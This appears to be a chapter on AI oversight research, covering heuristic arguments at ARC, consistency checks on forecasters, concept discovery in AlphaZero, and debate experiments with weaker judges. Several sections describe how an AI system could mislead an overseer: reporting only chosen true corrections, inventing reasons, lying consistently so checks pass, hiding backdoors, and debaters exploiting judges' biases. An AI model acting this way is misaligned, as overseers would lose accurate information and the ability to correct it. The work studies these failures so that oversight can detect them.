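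Other connections are harder to see than that one. Christiano and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the equation a³ + b³ = c³ and get an estimate of infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, including about three with a and b below a million. A search of that range finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time, and in fact the equation has no solutions at all. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through an algebraic identity, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. Accounting for this identity changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

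Heuristic arguments often work. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no positive integer solutions, while the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. Christiano and colleagues also sampled the unsolved problems in number theory that have Wikipedia pages, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments.

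New facts can overturn a heuristic estimate in this way, but not a valid proof, because a proof is a deduction. The probability attached to an estimate doesn't include the risk that someone will notice a new connection, so the argument about cubes could give a probability of 1 and still be wrong.

### Showing only some of the corrections

Suppose an AI system knows all the corrections for twin primes but tells its overseer only about divisibility by 2. The overseer can check that this correction is right, but applying it raises their estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, which is 53 percent too high. If the system instead reports every correction except that one, the estimate falls to about 4,100. By choosing which corrections to report, the system can move the estimate to many values in between.

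An honest reasoner can mislead in the same way. The most obvious correction is for divisibility by 2, but on its own it makes the estimate worse, because 6,250 was only 23 percent too low and the correction raises it too far. A proof always brings the overseer closer to the truth, whoever supplied it, but Christiano and colleagues don't expect any way of weighing heuristic arguments to do the same.

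The overseer can catch some omissions by trying the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. For example, there are 1,224 twin prime pairs below 100,000. The estimate with the full set of corrections is 1,249, but with the correction for 2 alone it is 1,892, so the second estimate must be missing something. This test works only if the smaller problem needs the same corrections as the larger one. If a utility tested its tap estimate only on ordinary evenings, it would not learn whether the estimate holds during the cup final.

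An opponent could also supply the missing corrections. This should work well for twin primes, because after 2, 3 and 5 the remaining corrections together change the estimate by only 6 percent. It can fail when many small facts matter. In a simplified version of an example from Christiano and colleagues, a quantity is the sum of 900 numbers, each of which takes an hour to work out. Of these, 300 are +2 and 600 are −1, so the sum is 0. The overseer has no reason to expect any number to be positive or negative on average, so counts each one as 0 until somebody works it out.

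One debater argues for a high total and reveals 100 of the +2s, while the other argues for a low total and reveals 100 of the −1s. The estimate is now 200 − 100 = 100. After each has revealed 300 numbers, the estimate is 300, and it returns to 0 only when the second debater has revealed all 600 of the −1s. Both debaters told the truth and had equal time, but each +2 moved the estimate twice as far as each −1.

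An overseer could take into account how the debaters chose their facts. If a debater who wants the highest possible estimate offers only weak reasons, it probably has no strong ones. But this inference requires knowing something about the debater, so a rule based only on the arguments can't make it. Christiano and colleagues think the problem affects only "poorly behaved" quantities, but they haven't found a definition that separates these from the rest.

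### From prime numbers to neural networks

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use heuristic arguments to predict how neural networks will behave. They wanted a program that would do for these arguments what Lean's kernel does for proofs. It would take a quantity and any set of arguments about it, and return a best estimate of the quantity. They listed six properties that the program should have and knew of no program that had all six.

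Presuming that quantities are independent whenever their relationship is unknown can produce impossible estimates. Suppose three gauges, X, Y and Z, each have an average reading of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.9 between X and Y and also between Y and Z. Nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z, so we presume that it is 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. The correlation between X and Z must be at least 0.62. The program attempted in the paper made mistakes of this kind.

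ARC also tried to estimate how often small language models would produce very rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, estimates based on the models' internal workings were more accurate than simple random sampling but less accurate than the best black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. Researchers normally estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. ARC conjectures that a program given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can always estimate this average at least as accurately, with the same amount of computation, by analysing the network instead. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

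The purpose is to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring each condition separately takes only about three million in total. If the conditions are not independent, the estimate can be far too low. For example, if a single hidden cause triggers all three on one input in a billion, a catastrophe is a billion times more likely than estimated.

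### Never extrapolating from the cases checked

ARC therefore wants methods that never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Random sampling would estimate the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC instead presumes that the unchecked numbers average 0, so it divides 40 by the total count of 2³⁰ and gets almost exactly 0, which is much closer to the truth. The Riemann hypothesis implies that such averages shrink towards 0 about as fast as they would if the scores were independent.

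The same caution can lead to absurd estimates. If the program's default estimate is 0 and a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the program tries, the program will still estimate an average close to 0. *Competing with sampling* accepts this. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes that there must be a short explanation of why, and that the program should change its estimate only when it receives that explanation.

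These explanations are meant for programs to use, not for people to read, and they could be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible. One program would write the explanation while observing the network's training, and another would use it. ARC doesn't require the second program to verify the explanation. An overseer who ran both programs would know that the network hadn't selected what the explanation includes.

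This seems to be the right response to cherry-picking, because it controls who selects the considerations. But it only helps an overseer who can observe training. A bank that buys a finished classifier can't use this approach to rule out a backdoor. The ARC researcher thinks an overseer must observe training, because most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a finished program so that no efficient analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs.

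### What ARC has achieved so far

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched or beat sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the permanent of a table filled randomly with 1s and −1s. Its clearest success came in May 2026 with Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which studied simple layered networks with random, untrained weights.

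Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the average and spread of each neuron's output, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0, and its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is about 0.4. A formula gives this average without any samples. More accurate versions also track how groups of two, three or four neurons vary together, and largely ignore more complicated interactions. This extends the presumption of independence to larger groups.

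On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for sufficiently accurate estimates, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with random weights and certain simple neurons, and the guarantee holds on average over those weights.

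Even networks with random weights become harder to estimate as they get deeper. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, because its own fail as networks get deeper. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers. Real AI systems have trained weights, but the contest still uses random ones because good estimates for trained networks are hard to obtain even when the networks are tiny.

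Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that the explanation can be found without much more difficulty than training the network. His example is GPT-5.6, which solves simple random mathematics problems at a high rate. That rate can be measured by running the model, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works.

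ARC also doesn't yet know what form its explanations should take. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. So for now, an overseer can't use these methods to judge a real AI system.

### Debaters who can't explain their own heuristics

Debate has a related weakness when the debaters rely on heuristics. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate about which word is most likely to come next in an unfinished document. A model may predict this well by combining many statistical patterns, yet be unable to put them all into words for the judge. If another word is easier to defend, training that rewards winning may teach the model to argue for that word.

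Suppose a model's best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and a 50 percent chance of convincing the judge, while its second choice has a 20 percent chance of being right and a 70 percent chance of convincing the judge. A debater trained to win will argue for the second choice. Recchia and colleagues expect this to happen wherever pattern recognition works better than explicit reasoning, and suggest that it may happen more often as problems get harder. In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add that judges may then stop benefiting from stronger debaters.

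They haven't measured this effect, and a fall in the judge's accuracy wouldn't be enough to show it. The judge might have trouble following hard debates even if the debaters argued as honestly as before. Researchers would have to check whether the debaters still pointed to real flaws. *FindTheFlaws* makes this possible by providing correct and flawed solutions, most with errors marked or described by experts.

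In a debate about the hospital's pump, a model might predict a failure from a faint pattern across forty sensors. To give the judge an argument they can follow, it might then claim that the shaft is misaligned. If the opponent shows that the shaft is aligned, the model loses the debate, but the pump may still be about to fail.

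## Intuitive judgments given without reasons

A model that has detected a faint pattern across forty sensors could report a 93 percent chance that the pump will fail, with no explanation about the shaft. To an overseer, that figure is an intuition like a nurse's hunch, whether or not the model experiences anything. If the overseer insists on reasons, the model may invent some, which a later chapter covers.

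When a system gives no argument to check, the overseer can look at its track record, test whether its judgments are consistent with one another, or try to turn the intuition into something people can learn.

### When a hunch deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career exposing the errors of experts, while Gary Klein studied their successes. They expected to disagree about intuition and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, hold that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

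- The environment is regular enough to provide cues that predict the outcome.
- The person has had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it. Long-range political forecasters don't seem to meet it either. When Philip Tetlock tracked such experts for fifteen years, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

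Feedback can also be misleading when checking a prediction causes the predicted outcome. One physician in the early twentieth century often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had suspected. A utility could make the same mistake if it took apart every pump with a high score and damaged some of them.

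An overseer can often judge whether a machine has had enough practice, and whether there are reliable signs to learn from, without knowing the right answer. A network trained on the histories of a million pumps has had plenty of practice, and worn parts do tend to vibrate before they fail. But it has had no practice with a new type of pump. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have this kind of patchy expertise. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly.

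An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which officer candidates would do well, even after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be very consistent.

### What a track record costs

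A system's confidence is more useful when expressed as a number. A system is calibrated if events it assigns a 93 percent probability happen 93 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To test this, the overseer groups past forecasts by probability and counts how many in each group came true. As with held-out testing, the overseer doesn't need to know how the system reached its judgments, but does need many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

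Suppose a utility will rely on a system that is right 70 percent of the time but not on one that is right 60 percent of the time. It accepts the system if at least 122 of 181 forecasts are right. A system with a true accuracy of 60 percent would pass about 2.5 percent of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 70 percent would pass about 80 percent of the time. These rates meet the usual standards for such a test (two-sided 5 percent significance and 80 percent power), which require about 180 forecasts. To compare two systems with these accuracies on separate sets of questions, the utility would need about 360 forecasts from each.

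Smaller differences take more pumps to detect. By the same standards, it takes about 630 pumps with a score of 0.93 to tell whether they fail 93 percent of the time or only 90 percent, and the result provides little evidence about how often pumps with a score of 0.6 fail.

A utility that learns the outcomes of 20 forecasts a year would need nine years to collect 180, and by then it would probably have replaced the system. For some forecasts, such as whether a particular type of dam will collapse within a century, nobody can collect 180 outcomes.

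### Judgments that can't all be right

An overseer can sometimes find mistakes before the outcome is known. Suppose the network gives a pump a 93 percent chance of failing within three months and, when asked separately, an 85 percent chance of failing within six. Any pump that fails within three months also fails within six, so at least one of these figures must be wrong by 4 percentage points or more.

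Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using conflicts between a system's judgments to test it when nobody can grade those judgments individually. The overseer needs only a rule that connects the right answers to several questions, and doesn't have to know any of those answers.

Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person, scores equivalent positions consistently. Its scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.05 about 20 percent of the time, and by more than 0.5 about 0.09 percent of the time. In another test, on a position from a master-level game,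 Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but gave Black no chance once that move was made.

Any beginner can see that these pairs of scores conflict, but finding them may take a deliberate search. An algorithm that looked for conflicts found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before scoring made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

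Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of events and of their opposites. In 11 percent of pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 80 percent or more than 120 percent. When they told the model to consider both questions together, the share fell to 3 percent, but the model then contradicted itself more often when they reworded a question.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, later used ten kinds of check to test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, and found that they tend to be. One of the best checks was whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. On one set of questions, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. But adjusting a model's forecasts to agree with each other didn't reliably make them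 more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also point out that a forecaster who answers "50 percent" to everything passes several of the checks.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model. One model gave a share a 40.00 percent chance of a small fall the next day, a 38.33 percent chance of a small rise, and an 81.67 percent chance of one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33 percent. Suppose a gambler uses the model's odds to buy a bet on each of the first two outcomes and sell a bet on the third, and each bet pays a third of a pound if it wins. The gambler gains 1.1p whatever the share does. In the pump example, the guaranteed profit is 4p when the bets' possible payouts again total one pound. With that total, the profit in pence always equals the smallest error, in percentage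 points, that at least one of the forecasts must contain.

Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2p to 20p per pound, and the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase the profit tenfold. But Andrews and Sarkar stress that a forecaster can be coherent and badly wrong. For example, someone certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 percent offers the gambler no guaranteed profit.

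Reasons seem to help in reconciling conflicting forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), one simple method removed all the measured inconsistency but raised the forecasts' average squared error by 4 percent. Another method gave a second model the reasoning behind each forecast and trained it to reconcile them. This removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency and reduced the error by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7 percent. An overseer with only the numbers can see that two forecasts conflict but has little basis for deciding which one to change.

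A dishonest system could pass all these checks by telling the same lie throughout. If it answered every question about the hospital's pump as though the bearing were new, its probabilities would be consistent with each other but all too low.

### Turning a hunch into a lesson

The neonatal nurses couldn't at first explain how they recognised infections, but they described a range of cues when researchers questioned them closely about particular cases. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training course. Once someone has written down a cue, a hospital can test it against the blood results.

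Nobody can interview AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ideas in its internal activity instead:

1. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. In these positions, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a simple pattern of internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line, or weaker if the plan was to avoid something. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
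3. They trained an earlier version of the network on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if this helped with new examples. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27 percent of the remainder because these concepts fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

Fewer than 2 percent of the candidate concepts remained. Four top grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of those. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones.

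| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters improved from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the defences around Black's king, then retreated it to that square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and later solved two of the four new ones.

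This is encouraging but limited evidence. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, says only that the results "suggest an improvement". An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how far the players learned to agree with AlphaZero. The grandmasters could judge AlphaZero's ideas partly because they could play out the moves and see where they led. Even so, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

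### Advice from players who may be lying

LordWilmgaddark's *Deception chess* sets out the rules for an informal experiment in which some advisers, unlike AlphaZero with the grandmasters, have a reason to mislead. An inexperienced player faces a chess program of medium strength and gets advice from three stronger players, two of whom are trying to make the player lose. The game is meant to resemble AI research done with the help of an AI system that may be malicious.

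In the first game, the player was rated roughly 850, the advisers about 1550 and the opposing program perhaps 1250. A player rated 400 points below an opponent would normally score about 9 percent. This player won, but hadn't worked out whom to trust, and at the end gave a 70 percent probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

The details are also less reassuring than the result. The liars mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game, to build up trust. On move 21, the honest adviser recommended a mistake, one of the liars argued against it, and the player followed the liar, whose move was the best one. Later the honest adviser proposed a pawn move that led to a winning endgame, but everyone was suspicious because it gave up material, and the player chose something else. The program also gave away a pawn for nothing. The organiser arranged only two games, which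 is too few to show much about how often people can recognise deceptive advice.

One of the liars had recommended a bad king move and felt he couldn't withdraw it, because no specific reply refuted it. He noticed that an honest adviser with a strong feeling about a move would also have stuck to it. When a recommendation rests on a general sense of the position, a liar and an honest expert can behave in the same way, which makes it hard for the player to tell them apart.

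### Knowing whatever the network knows

The overseer would be much safer if it knew everything the system knew. Christiano (2019) asks in *Towards formalizing universality* whether large teams of people, or debates before a human judge, could achieve this, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally can't understand it. Roughly, he calls an overseer universal if it is better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself.

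Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a pump failure at 40 percent and a network puts it at 93 percent. The overseer is better informed on this question if someone who trusts it learns both figures and still expects 40 percent to be right. If they move towards 93 percent, the network may have information the overseer lacks. A universal overseer would be hard to trick. If a network designed a computer with a hidden backdoor, using information that the backdoor would work, the overseer would have that information too.

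Christiano considers programs that a search selected because they correctly predicted past cases. What such a program knows can be easier or harder to match, depending on how the program works.

The program might use deduction, starting from a few assumptions, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", and drawing conclusions from them. The overseer can follow the steps and see that the assumptions would explain the past cases well. That is evidence for the assumptions, and the overseer can then draw the same conclusions about new cases.

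The program might model a conversation between Alice and Bob by simulating every atom in the room. The overseer can test the physics against past cases in the same way, but the simulation gives it only a list of atoms. To learn anything about Alice and Bob, it also needs a bridging hypothesis about which arrangements of atoms correspond to which facts about people.

**Alien reasoning.** Christiano's example is a program that fills in a square table of numbers. It makes the table's determinant (a single number calculated from all the entries) as large as possible within certain constraints, then outputs one entry as its forecast. In a small version, the program has to choose r in this table:

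```
1     0.3   0.2
0.3   0.3   r
0.2   r     0.2
```

The determinant is 0.03 + 0.12r − r², which is largest when r is 0.06. So the program forecasts 6 percent, and we can suppose its forecasts have a good record. Someone who sees only this procedure would not know why it works.

Each row and column of the matrix stands for a statement. The first statement is known to be true, the second is "the bearing is worn" and the third is "the intake is clogged". Each entry is the probability that the statements for its row and column are both true. The program's answer of 0.06 is 0.3 × 0.2, so maximising the determinant here amounts to assuming that the two faults are independent.

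In Christiano's version, the table can be much larger and nobody has labelled the rows. He doesn't think an overseer can count on finding an argument like the one above. Finding it may be much harder than finding the program, and a version people could follow may be far longer than the program. Many successful programs may have no neat argument behind them.

This is why programs that "just work" worried him more than AI systems that design other AI systems. If one system designs another, it presumably has some reason to expect the new one to work, and an overseer that understood the first system would learn that reason. But when a search keeps a program only because it predicted well, such a reason may never have existed.

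### Can an overseer learn to read it?

Christiano hoped that a good enough reasoner could still work out what the rows mean. Suppose the program sets the whole second row to 0 whenever the maintenance log records a new bearing. The label "the bearing is worn" would explain this, and together with the other labels it would also explain why the forecasts are good. One hypothesis that explains both is more believable than two separate coincidences. He hoped that finding such labels would not be much harder than finding the program, but he called the discussion speculative.

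AlphaZero offers some support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although nothing in its training encouraged it to think like a person. But the researchers already knew which concepts to look for. When Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that had no human name, they had to discard more than 98 percent of their candidates, and some of the world's best players only partly learned the rest. Their method also finds only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the network's activity.

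A label can also fit every past case and still be wrong, as with Goodman's emeralds. The second row might stand for "the bearing is worn" or for "the sensor reads as if the bearing is worn". Both labels fit the same forecasts as long as the sensor works. If the sensor on the hospital's pump breaks and keeps sending normal readings, an overseer who chose the first label will conclude that the bearing is fine.

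## Experiments with weaker judges

To measure how often a weaker judge is right, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Most of these researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is usually in a consultancy. For example, an operator may read only one system's explanation of a pump's vibration.

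### Evidence the judge can't see

The early experiments used reading comprehension, with debaters who could read a long text that the judge might not see. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly help human judges. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results from skilled human debaters who could quote a text the judge couldn't see, though not from GPT-4 debaters. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI debaters could help too. But when Kenton and colleagues gave the judge all the information the debaters had, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, the gains over consultancy were small. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence rather than judges checking it better.

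These comparisons also tended to make debate look better than it was, because the researchers often made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes then came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant free to choose which answer to defend would presumably argue for the wrong one less often.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) supports the retrieval explanation. Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade did not raise it. But the judge was nearly as accurate, at around 77 percent, when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge seems to have benefited from reading both sides' evidence and very little from reading their rebuttals.

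Detective stories test abduction. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about mysteries they hadn't read. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. They could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias by making them longer, adding technical jargon or logical fallacies, or repeatedly returning to the first information that side had given.

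The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each technique to establish its separate effect. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would also select arguments that sway judges, on a much larger scale.

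Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the stories themselves may explain it, because the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. If the two groups were about equal in size, as planned, judges were right about 52 percent of the time overall, barely better than chance. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest.

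### Code and puzzles the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge that has all the evidence but is less capable than the debaters. One strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. The critic, another instance of the same model, decides whether it agrees, and the two then exchange rebuttals. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution alone. Neither condition makes a model defend an answer it disagrees with, so the experiment tests consultancy more fairly than the earlier studies did.

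The judges saw solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 coloured-grid puzzles like those used to test analogical reasoning. Checking a program is mostly deduction, and one input that produces the wrong output shows that the program is wrong. Finding the rule behind a puzzle takes induction or analogy from a few examples, but checking whether a proposed rule fits those examples is also deduction.

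The score, called macro-F1, averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60 percent of solutions were right, a judge who approved them all would be 60 percent accurate but would score only 37.5 out of 100. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give these scores for the five pairings:

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Score after consultancy | Score after debate | Score after one critique |
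|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

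Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the last two. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 percentage points in the first three, so the gains don't depend on the choice of score. They came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. However, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain in the first pairing from 14 points to 7.

Two conditions held in all three successful pairings and in neither of the others:

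- The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution.
- The judge checked the critic's claims for itself instead of summarising them.

The researchers assessed the second condition by reviewing transcripts of correct verdicts. The judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91 percent of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of consultancies but only 31 percent of debates, where it may have relied on the critic's opinion instead. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show which one matters more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable.

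Even the judges that checked relied heavily on the critic. After a debate, their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues also suspect a good deal of "rubber stamping". A judge like this would have little protection against a deliberately misleading critic.

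In the successful pairings, the rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. In the code experiments, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap with debate, which suggests that the benefit came from independent criticism and not just from more text. An overseer could therefore save money by asking for one critique and no rebuttals.

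Results on a later set of mathematics problems suggest that consultancy can lower a judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 when it was given the solution with nobody defending it, 68.2 after a consultancy, and 74.6 after a debate. Debate avoided most of the drop seen with a one-sided defence, but it did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

In the online discussion, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, so the method is just a more elaborate grader. The objection seems right, and Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates weren't adversarial. Their results are good evidence about honest critics but don't show what happens when the critic gains from misleading the judge.

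Another commenter noted that the debater and judge always came from the same model family and might have the same blind spots. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a check that takes less computation and can use models from different families. It gives one model's answer to a second model and measures how improbable the answer is under the second model. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model assigned a lower probability to a wrong answer than to a right one about 73 percent of the time. Using the first model's own uncertainty to tell wrong answers from right ones worked 59 percent of the time. The second model didn't have to be more capable, because the size of the ability gap barely correlated with how well the check worked. The check was less reliable on arithmetic word problems, and it gives the overseer no explanation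 to examine.

### Specialist claims

Judges often can't tell from the material in front of them whether a factual claim is true, so they have to weigh testimony. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known technologies. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market (true) or only supported exploratory research (false). About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the main experiment, each judge chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

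Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy, though the fall could easily be chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but a judge who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved, to 50 percent on average. The 507 people were split among five versions of the experiment, and judging from the percentages, this debate group had only about 92 judges and the consultancy group about 80. With groups that small, the difference between final accuracies of 57.6 and 48.8 percent could also be chance.

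Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Across the single-judge debates and the group experiment, judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, though only 28 percent of judges were that confident. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of small groups from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting the members discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

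Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this may have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

Carro and colleagues suggest several reasons why people gained more. The models had probably met most of the facts in training, so their scores started high and a debate could add little. Judging debates may also be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. Finally, debate may work best when the ability gap between judge and debater is moderate, and Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater and Gemma too far below it. But the human judges presumably had the largest gap, and they improved. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the people and the models differed in both prior knowledge and ability.

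The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a false belief, then had panels of seven discuss the debate. When all seven were copies of Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. Extra copies of the same model added little, as with repeated runs of a proof checker.

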